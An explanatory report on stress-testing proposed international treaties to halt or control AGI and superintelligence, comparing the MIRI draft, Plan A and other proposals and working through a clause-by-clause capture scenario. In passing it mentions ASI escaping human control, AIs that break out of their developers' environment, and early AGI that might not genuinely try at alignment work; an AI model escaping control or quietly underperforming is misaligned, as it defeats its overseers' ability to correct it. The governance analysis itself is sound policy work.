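# Stress-testing proposed AGI treaties against different timelines and takeovers

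## The agreements that have been proposed

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements to slow, halt or jointly control the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the artificial superintelligence (ASI) that might follow it. AGI means an AI system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, and ASI means one that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. No government has adopted any of the drafts. Each one rests on assumptions about when such systems will arrive, how fast they will improve, which states will obey the rules and who will control the bodies that enforce them. Stress-testing an agreement means checking whether it would still work if those assumptions were wrong. The check has to start from the agreement's terms: what it forbids or permits, who enforces it, how compliance is verified,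 and when it ends.

### Basic terms, and the case for a treaty

Training a modern AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it through an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or a ban. It is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what people worry about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to restrict models by their capabilities directly, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, while a developer can estimate the FLOP.

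An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that speeds itself up because AI systems do the AI research. This matters for treaties because AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years, which is less time than diplomats usually need to settle a dispute. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Its methods include inspectors, satellites, sales records, informants and, for AI, devices that monitor what a computer chip is doing.

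Scher and colleagues start from the risk that ASI would escape human control and cause human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%. A country that halts development alone, by passing a law, does little to reduce this risk. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025 for the time needed to reach the existing frontier, not ASI. The argument holds even if the figures are off by a fair amount, but it assumes that ASI is dangerous to everyone, whoever builds it. Domestic law also gives foreign governments no right to inspect data centres, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

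### The MIRI draft

MIRI's technical governance team released its agreement in November 2025, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The agreement's fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It is the most detailed of the proposals, though the team still calls the numbers in it guesses.

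Article I commits each party not to develop ASI and not to permit work that materially advances toward it. Article II defines ASI as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test whether a model meets that definition. Under the draft, the parties therefore presume that any unauthorised development beyond the compute limits is an attempt to build ASI, which makes the ban depend almost entirely on those limits.

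Each party bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report in advance, give officials supervised access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, either of whom can refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Models that predate the agreement have a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and nobody can recall the openly released ones. Officials may also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

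The ban's threshold is a little below the compute developers used to train strong models when MIRI wrote the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure as a buffer against better algorithms.

To enforce any of this, the parties need to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The threshold also fits the FLOP limits, because under optimistic but realistic conditions 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years of continuous running to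 reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

Inspectors could monitor the declared facilities with cameras, power measurements and network monitoring, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If these methods don't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to their final site. This is more practical because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them.

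The research restrictions are the most contentious part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike them, but include them because better algorithms could let developers get around the compute limits. Such improvements have historically cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP model with a run under 10²² FLOP, which requires no permission. Some advances also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about seven on its own.

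Article VIII restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose systems, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. An office within the agreement's technical body classifies this research as either "controlled", which states monitor, or "banned". Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff in total, so these checks are plausible. The drafters admit that they would work less well against a handful of people using ordinary computers to develop an alternative to current methods.

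An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body runs the daily work. Its Director-General can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If someone produces credible evidence of a hidden site, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Because the order needs consensus, either the United States or China can block an inspection on its own soil. Each side would then have to rely on its own intelligence service, with which the Technical Body must share everything it knows.

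*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text published as an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits as the later version and much of the same wording. But it gives authority to a new international agency with a fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority can order an inspection. Medium-sized training runs go ahead automatically if the agency fails to respond within thirty days, whereas the later version requires two signatures. Anyone testing "the MIRI treaty" against a cheating superpower or a captured council has to specify which version they mean.

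Enforcement begins with sanctions and visa bans and can escalate to force. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware, against a state or group trying to build ASI. The acting state needs credible evidence and must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action's necessity and proportionality.

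The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues expect it to last for as long as ASI remains too dangerous to build, potentially decades. They suggest lifting it once there is a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success (in getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that would proceed cautiously. A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. These terms go further than any withdrawal clause the drafters found in earlier treaties.

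The drafters believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", meaning in late 2025. This was partly because they judged, as of August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance ASI much just by being used. On that assumption, inspectors can concentrate on training. If models already in use can do serious AI research, the parties would also have to police what people use them for, which the drafters say is harder and might become impossible.

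### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, takes a different view of how long a halt can last. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a detailed story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The organisation presents the story as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the release on 9 July, summarised the reasoning as being that people cannot stave off superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready.

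Plan A has no numbered articles, so its terms have to be drawn from the narrative and its supplements. One accessible account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks for himself and not for the organisation. The plot makes a large assumption for a stress test, which Alexander states openly. The American government makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including by trying to cheat.

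In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably with monitoring to confirm that chips are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. The two governments see each other's work, object to what alarms them, and negotiate over whether to ban it, rather than relying on a fixed list of forbidden research like the one in MIRI's Article VIII. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this process the "beating heart" of the setup.

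Under one proposal, existing companies keep building AI, but only in monitored data centres and below a ceiling on capability. From the early 2030s, the US and China raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They keep those systems inside heavily guarded data centres and use enormous numbers of them to work on alignment.

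Under Plan A, each country, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies, and all the others could verify what was going on, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. To make verification possible, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace nearly all the old ones and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. The plan allows for a small number of old chips staying hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would need one or two years of development. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. If they are right, expense is not a serious objection.

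In the story, governments give AI systems the final say over a few critical levers, including nuclear weapons, around 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned. Elected and party leaders continue to run ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows, although Alexander calls that timing a narrative convenience and would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

Plan A sets a deadline because it expects the deal to weaken over time. Alexander cites the record of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. A longer halt also gives hidden projects more time to make progress. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve until a computer of the size a university might own can train something dangerous, and no inspector can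 keep up. MIRI would address this last problem by restricting the research itself. Plan A would slow the research only modestly, since stopping it entirely might require authoritarian methods, and aims to finish its work before the problem gets out of hand.

Plan A relies on AI systems to finish the alignment research in time, and the two proposals disagree about whether to do this. Scher and colleagues, writing before Plan A appeared, call the general idea "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", because early AGI systems might be unable to solve the problem, or might not be trying to. Neither side has conclusive evidence, since nobody has seen a halt on a technology this valuable hold for decades, or an untrusted AI system produce alignment work that people could safely rely on.

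### A shared laboratory, a long ban, a conditional pause

Proposals for a treaty limiting compute go back at least to 2023, when Miotti and Wasil offered a short template in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. States would ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute and then negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. The template is now of historical interest, since the MIRI draft contains the same provision in far more detail.

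In the same year, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it, guard it closely and share the benefits, and they would impose a moratorium on all such work outside it. Narrow AI, which does one sort of task, could flourish everywhere. The attraction of a single project is that it removes the race. The paper does not address the moratorium's political feasibility or the specific rules for enforcing it, so there is little on verification to test. It also sets no end date for the monopoly.

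ControlAI, a campaign organisation that Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan has three phases. In the first, states prevent anyone from building ASI for twenty years, the minimum for getting the foundations right. National regulators license large training runs and prohibit certain kinds of system, including AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that can break out of the environment their developers keep them in. The second phase adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo the national rules. These are a safety commission to set and supervise common limits, a tribunal for disputes, and a joint laboratory, clearly derived from MAGIC, where countries pool their research. Humanity turns to building transformative AI under human control only in the third phase. The plan puts national law first, which the MIRI drafters would consider too weak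 to stand on its own for long.

The conditional AI safety treaty is the mildest of the five. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and assembles a treaty from the parts that seemed most feasible. Developers could go past a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to evaluate advanced models, would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' information security and corporate governance. If the risk looked unacceptable, the institutes could order a pause. States might find this treaty easier to sign because it would restrict them little until then. But it depends on the auditors recognising danger in time, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can.

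| Proposal | What it forbids or permits | Who enforces it | How parties check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; prior approval from 10²² FLOP; limits on research | US–China council; sanctions, then force | Chip registers, on-site inspectors, intelligence services, interviews | No date; when ASI is safe to build |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | A pause, then training below a shared and rising ceiling | Each state, over its own companies | Mutual audits of data centres; open research | Handover to aligned AI around 2040 |
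| *A Narrow Path* | No ASI for twenty years; licences for large training runs | National regulators, later an international commission | Licensing and oversight of compute | After at least twenty years |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI only inside one consortium | Member states, through a moratorium | Largely open | No date |
| Conditional treaty | Training above a threshold only under oversight | Network of AI safety institutes | Audits of models, security and governance | No date; pauses depend on risk |

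### What governments had agreed by October 2026

No binding treaty limits the development of AGI or ASI. The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap AI development. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers of general-purpose models must do extra testing and reporting. Developers who meet these duties may exceed the threshold, which is ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training altogether.

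The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to every design above, are now talking about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese statement, which The Express Tribune covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The two governments have committed to talk but have not yet made any commitments on training, chips or inspections.

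Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it binds no other state. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026).

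In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical six-stage path from the world of 2025 to their full agreement. Stage two includes secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials, annual confidential disclosures of important AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel would fit in this stage. The disclosures and notices do not exist yet, and the training limits take effect only at stage four.

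## What it means to stress-test a treaty

A stress test is a structured check of whether something still does its job when the assumptions behind it fail. The idea comes from engineering and finance. Bank regulators, for example, assume a severe recession, whether or not they expect one, and work out whether each bank would stay solvent. Someone testing an AI treaty might assume that a member state has a hidden data centre, or that one faction has taken over the inspectorate, and then work out what the treaty's rules would allow, require or fail to prevent.

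A stress test is different from a forecast, which is a claim about what will probably happen. It can be worth testing a treaty against a future that has only a one in twenty chance of happening, or one whose odds nobody can agree on.

A stress test also differs from red-teaming, in which critics are paid or asked to find faults in a plan. Red-teamers can attack anything in any order, and they are often the best source of bad futures to test against. But even excellent red-teaming can leave it unclear which of the treaty's clauses held up.

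In a wargame, people play the parties and make decisions under pressure. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises of this general type that they ran for RAND, an American research organisation. In these, 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Wargames are good for part of a stress test because players do foolish and inventive things that an analyst at a desk would never have written down. But players may spend a whole day without reaching the clause that matters.

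A legal review is narrower than a stress test. Lawyers check whether a treaty's text is consistent, whether it conflicts with existing law and whether its obligations bind anyone. A treaty can pass that review and still be useless, for example because it lets a superpower block inspections of its own territory.

### The steps

The procedure owes a good deal to assumption-based planning, a method that planners first used to adjust the US Army's plans after the Cold War. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, has planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan fails without it, and vulnerable if it could plausibly turn out false during the plan's lifetime. Applied to a treaty, the work goes roughly like this:

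1. List the clauses, noting who may or must do what under each.
2. Write down what has to be true for each clause to work.
3. Choose futures in which it is false.
4. Fix in advance what will count as failure.
5. Trace events clause by clause. At each point, ask who knows what, what the rules let them do next, and what they would want to do.
6. Revise the text and run the test again, including on the futures it passed the first time.

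People are most likely to skip the fourth step, but it matters because without a fixed standard, almost any outcome can look like a partial success after the fact. If inspectors find a hidden project after eighteen months, whether verification worked depends on how far the project had got. The testers should settle the acceptable limit before they know the result.

Dewar's method also gives planners three ways to deal with an assumption they can't eliminate. Shaping actions make the assumption less likely to fail, hedging actions prepare for its failure, and signposts are events to watch for as early signs that it may be failing.

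### One clause from start to finish

Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, gives the Director-General an emergency power to change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". Either the United States or China can stop a change from lasting beyond thirty days.

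For this to work, somebody has to notice the danger in time, the two governments have to be able to agree within thirty days, and lowering a limit on paper has to change what people do with their chips. The Director-General also has to be honest, which is especially important because the text covers "changes" of any sort. The drafters probably had tightening in mind, but the clause doesn't rule out loosening.

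We test these assumptions against three futures. In the first, institutions are honest and takeoff is fast, meaning that AI goes quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the second, institutions are honest and AGI is still many years away. In the third, the technical body has been captured, meaning that one person or a small group controls it and uses its powers for themselves, even though its formal structure may look unchanged.

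Suppose the testers agree that the clause fails if a necessary cut lapses while the danger remains, or if anyone can lawfully train a model above the existing cap of 10²⁴ FLOP against the will of either Council member.

In a **fast takeoff**, a new training method cuts the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as the transformer did. A run at the cap now produces what would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before. To restore the old margin, the Director-General cuts the cap to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the monitored cluster size from 16 H100-equivalents to about two. Officials must then find many small clusters. The draft gave them 120 days to find the larger ones when the agreement began, so on day thirty they are probably still looking. At that point either government can veto the extension, and the one whose companies invented the method has an obvious reason to. If it does, the cut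 lapses and the clause fails, even though everyone has followed the rules.

A defender of the draft could reply that two governments frightened enough to sign it would approve the cut within a week. That may well be right, but the clause then depends on both staying frightened, and it is useful to write that assumption down.

**Late arrival.** If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, as they have historically, the gain over ten years would be about 59,000-fold. The draft's research restrictions should slow this down a lot. Either way, no single day would count as an emergency, so the emergency clause holds up in this scenario mainly because it would rarely be needed. The parties would have to lower the thresholds through the ordinary procedure, where each also has a veto.

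**Capture.** The Director-General secretly works for a faction in one of the two Council states. The faction wants to train a powerful model without supervision, but the treaty caps runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for any run above 10²² FLOP. The Director-General declares an emergency and raises both limits to 10²⁷ FLOP, because the inspectors could still block the run if only the cap were raised. In thirty days, 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 130 times the old cap. The faction keeps the model after the change lapses at the end of the thirty days.

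The other Council state might see that the chips were busy, since they sit in declared facilities. But it would have trouble calling this a breach, because the presumption in Article II covers only work that exceeds the limits, and this run was within the limits as they then stood. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the state could try to veto the change at once. But under the emergency clause, such changes also "remain in effect for thirty days", and the text doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. Dismissing the Director-General would presumably take consensus, which the faction's own government could block, so the clause fails more badly here than it did before.

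One possible revision is to let the Director-General tighten the limits alone but require both governments' consent to loosen them. The period could also grow from 30 days to 180, so that officials have time to finish searching for small clusters.

The retest shows that capture is now possible by a different route, the exceptions in Article IV. These can allow runs above the cap for any activity the Director-General deems safe, and they don't lapse after thirty days. A Council member can veto an exception, but only if it finds out in time, so the revision should add a notice period. The longer emergency period helps in a fast takeoff but makes capture somewhat worse. A Director-General who favoured one country could ban a research method that only its rival uses, and the ban would now last six months instead of one. As a hedge, the two governments might do better to agree in advance on a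 schedule of cuts, each of which takes effect automatically when inspectors measure a jump of a given size.

### Choosing between whole agreements

Most proposals will fail in some possible future, but not all in the same one. Choosing between them would be easier if people knew how likely each future was. Analysts call uncertainty "deep" when nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the possibilities, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) puts it for climate policy. The chance that someone captures an inspectorate that doesn't exist yet is surely uncertain in this way.

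Robust decision making is a family of methods for such problems. Its users look for a policy that performs acceptably across many futures, instead of the best policy for the future they consider most likely. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as a cycle. Decision-makers state their goals and options, and analysts test each option against many possible futures. They then look for what the bad cases have in common, weigh the trade-offs, and repeat the process with better options until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy.

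In climate or water policy, a computer model generates the cases. One early analysis compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 simulated futures. No comparable model exists for a treaty on superintelligence, so people have to assign the scores by judgement. The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of how any real proposal would do.

| Invented scores (0 worst, 100 best) | Honest institutions, fast takeoff | Honest institutions, late arrival | Captured treaty body | Worst score | Largest regret |
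|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive project | 80 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Licensing by several states | 50 | 70 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Halt | 75 | 35 | 40 | 35 | 35 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its scores in each future multiplied by that future's probability. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three futures in order, the exclusive project has an expected value of 66.5, the halt 59.5 and licensing 55.5. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the halt is highest at 53, followed by licensing at 52 and the exclusive project at 46.

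In both cases a fast takeoff is twice as likely as a late arrival, so the only disagreement is about the probability of capture. If that ratio stays fixed, the exclusive project is best when the probability of capture is below 25%, the halt is best between 25% and 50%, and licensing is best above 50%. These thresholds are more useful than any single total because people who disagree about the exact probability might still agree on whether it is above or below 25%.

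Maximin selects the option with the highest worst-case score, which here is licensing, with 45. Because the rule ignores probabilities, one terrible future can determine the choice, however unlikely it is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* warns that the rule's choices are often too conservative. If everyone agreed that capture had a 1% chance, choosing licensing over the exclusive project would give up about 16 points of expected value to guard against it.

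Minimax regret depends less on the worst case. The regret of an option in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future. In a fast takeoff the best available score is 80, so licensing, with 50, has a regret of 30. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across the futures is smallest. Licensing wins again, with a largest regret of 30, against 35 for the halt and 40 for the exclusive project. Climate researchers use the rule in much the same way. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 versions of a climate-economy model, finds the best policy for each, and then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the versions.

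When plans are ranked by regret, the winner can depend on options nobody wants. A reckless fourth plan might score 90 in a fast takeoff and zero in both other futures. No sensible person would choose it, but adding it would raise the best score for a fast takeoff to 90. The largest regret for licensing would then rise to 40, while the halt's would stay at 35, making the halt the winner. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some influence over the result.

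The scores are a bigger worry. With the second set of probabilities, the halt's total is only one point higher than licensing's, and lowering the halt's score under capture from 40 to 37 would reverse the order. A scale from 0 to 100 also understates how bad a catastrophe would be. If a captured exclusive project means a permanent dictatorship, perhaps it should score minus 200 instead of 5. The exclusive project's total with the first set of probabilities would then be 46, well below the halt's, even though the probabilities are the same. So the table can show people which of their disagreements would change the choice, but it can't settle which agreement is best.

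### What testing people have proposed

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) makes the general case for testing AI policies this way. It argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better, often because the story needs an actor to ignore its incentives for no stated reason. For instance, someone proposes an international agreement and forgets that countries that would otherwise be racing are probably looking for ways out of it. The post's remedy is to keep asking what happens next, and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. A reader commented under the post that the second question assumes too much, because leaders also act on ego and whim.

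*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the day after releasing Plan A, calls for more scenarios. It says that nobody has publicly worked out the rival plans in nearly as much depth, which makes any contradictions in them harder to find. Its candidates for new scenarios include an indefinite halt, arms control for AI chips, an international project to build frontier AI while regulation keeps everyone else well behind, and a version of Plan A that starts with domestic regulation.

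The same post calls for variants of Plan A that keep the broad design but make a significant change. Tom Davidson has criticized Plan A because the world would keep accumulating chips that the rules keep away from dangerous research. If the rules collapsed, developers could very quickly use all of that "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion. One variant could answer this criticism by limiting the chips themselves, and readers could then compare how a collapse would unfold under each plan.

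A stress test could also vary the estimate of how much cutting research compute slows an intelligence explosion, since the whole approach depends on it. The organisation's best guess is that a tenfold cut makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would have taken six months would take three years on the central guess, but it might take 21 months or four years. The test would check whether Plan A's schedule works at both ends of that range.

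In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) discusses a single AGI project under the US government, not a treaty, but a shared international laboratory would face many of the same problems. She recommends a separate body to gather intelligence on rivals and prepare for crises. It would write detailed plans for five cases: an American pause on safety grounds, a military threat from a nuclear-armed rival, a Chinese AGI, an attempt by project insiders to seize power, and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). She wants these plans to be about as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US nuclear war plan from 1961 to 2003.

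The body has to be separate because the people building AGI have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste in building the atomic bomb on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She says much less about the power grab. She suggests that it may call for emergency shutdowns or military intervention, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her scope. She doesn't address the hardest case, in which the person seizing power is the one who would order the intervention.

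The proposal closest to the clause-by-clause method came from Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University, which presented it on 7 July 2026 at the WSIS Forum, a United Nations meeting on the information society. The programme entry, ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), distinguishes tabletop exercises, which rehearse who responds to a crisis and how fast, from the organisers' wargames, which test whether a treaty clause or regulation holds under pressures such as hostile actors and a coalition that breaks apart. The organisers claim that no equivalent method exists, which is a little strong given how long assumption-based planning has been around, but their focus on clauses is unusual and welcome. The entry predates the session and contains no results, and it does not mention AGI timelines or capture.

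Girven, who co-wrote *Infinite Potential*, hopes the simulation platform of that name will become a "living testbed" on which governments and others can check their assumptions before a crisis.

A limited search turned up no published protocol that varies both when AGI arrives and who controls the institutions. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* comes closest. Its recommended questions include what happens if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, and what happens if timelines are longer and China has time to build its own chip supply chain, but it poses these separately. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, including automated AI research and a multilateral agreement, but none of them covers who controls the institutions.

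This gap matters because the two dangers interact. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty body has a 2% chance of capture each year. The chance is then about 6% over three years and about 33% over twenty. The MIRI draft limits a Director-General to two four-year terms, so the Council would have to appoint at least three in twenty years, and each appointment is an opportunity for capture. A tester who varies only the timeline will tend to see extra years as extra time for safety research, while one who varies only who is in charge will tend to miss how long the safeguards have to last.

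### When the authors write the scenarios

An obvious objection is that people who write a plan will also write scenarios that it survives. Plan A is open to this objection because its American government makes only good choices. Even an honest author has trouble writing a hard test, because the futures that would break a plan are often the ones its author didn't think of.

The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that writing a scenario can make authors more confident while they remain confused about whatever they glossed over. People also tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The paper therefore treats one plausible success story as a minimum requirement, much as a client would reject a builder's bid that lacked a blueprint but wouldn't award the contract just because a bid included one.

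Their best evidence that the exercise can expose flaws in their own plan comes from drafting their scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause at a certain point, then realised that the agreement would need verification technology that mostly didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They say this discovery also changed what they now recommend governments do, which is a real revision to the plan. A sceptic could say that the episode proves the objection, because they hit a problem and changed the story to get around it. That criticism would be fair if they had just assumed that the technology turned up on time, since this would have fixed the story without improving the plan.

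A few rules would make the second kind of repair harder. Authors could publish their definition of failure before they write any scenarios, and let critics choose some of the futures. They would have to present every fix as either a change to the treaty's text or a stated assumption that readers can dispute. They would also report the futures in which their plan failed and the ones they chose not to test.

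A hostile outside critic can always invent a future so bleak that no agreement would survive it, and we learn little from a plan's failure there. It helps to run the rival plans, and the option of having no treaty, through the same future, because a future in which they all fail can't help anyone choose between them. The AI Futures Project said in July that it was considering sizeable cash prizes for useful follow-up research. It could reasonably offer one for a plausible future in which Plan A fails but one of its competitors survives.

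## Choosing the futures to test against

The result of a stress test depends heavily on which futures the testers choose. If they run a treaty through fifty futures with different chip prices, training methods and member states, but the inspectors are honest in all fifty, they will learn a lot about verification but nothing about what happens when inspectors are captured. For each assumption the treaty relies on, a fair set should include at least one future where that assumption is false. Each future also has to be internally consistent. Testers learn nothing when a treaty fails in a future where one company is two years ahead of everyone and five companies are tied for the lead.

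The set should also include futures that the treaty's drafters think unlikely, because they have probably put the least work into those. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, includes such futures at both ends of its range. In some, people control an ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this highly unlikely on short timelines, but they include it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. In another, AI barely improves between 2026 and 2030, which they call highly unrealistic but use to mark the lower bound. A stall is a harder test for a treaty than it sounds, because the parties would be paying for inspections year after year while the danger failed to appear.

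### Six variables

The arrival date of AGI affects how long a treaty has to last, and takeoff speed affects how quickly its members must respond when something changes. The number of leading developers matters because inspecting two national projects is much less work than inspecting twenty companies in eight countries. The difficulty of making AI safe determines whether a short pause is enough or the agreement has to last through several generations of politicians. Any clause that needs both American and Chinese consent depends on relations between the two countries. The last variable is who controls the institutions, including the treaty body, the national regulators and the AI companies.

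These variables affect one another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out that the first project to automate AI research might make decades of progress in a few months and pull far ahead of its competitors. A scenario with a fast takeoff and ten evenly matched developers is therefore possible, but it needs an explanation of why none of them pulled ahead.

### Three published sets

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then narrowed them to nine yes-or-no parameters that seemed roughly independent. For example, automated AI research counts as a yes once AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. The staff dropped parameters that they thought acted mainly through one of the nine, including theft of algorithms and model weights, a Chinese move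 against Taiwan, and a jump to ASI in under a month. Dropping these may be reasonable for general policy work, but someone testing the MIRI draft would want to restore all three, partly because the draft's chip tracking depends on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. At the fast end, automated research drives rapid growth towards general-purpose agents, while at the gradual end progress levels off and AI systems stay narrower. Either one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, which makes ten futures in all.

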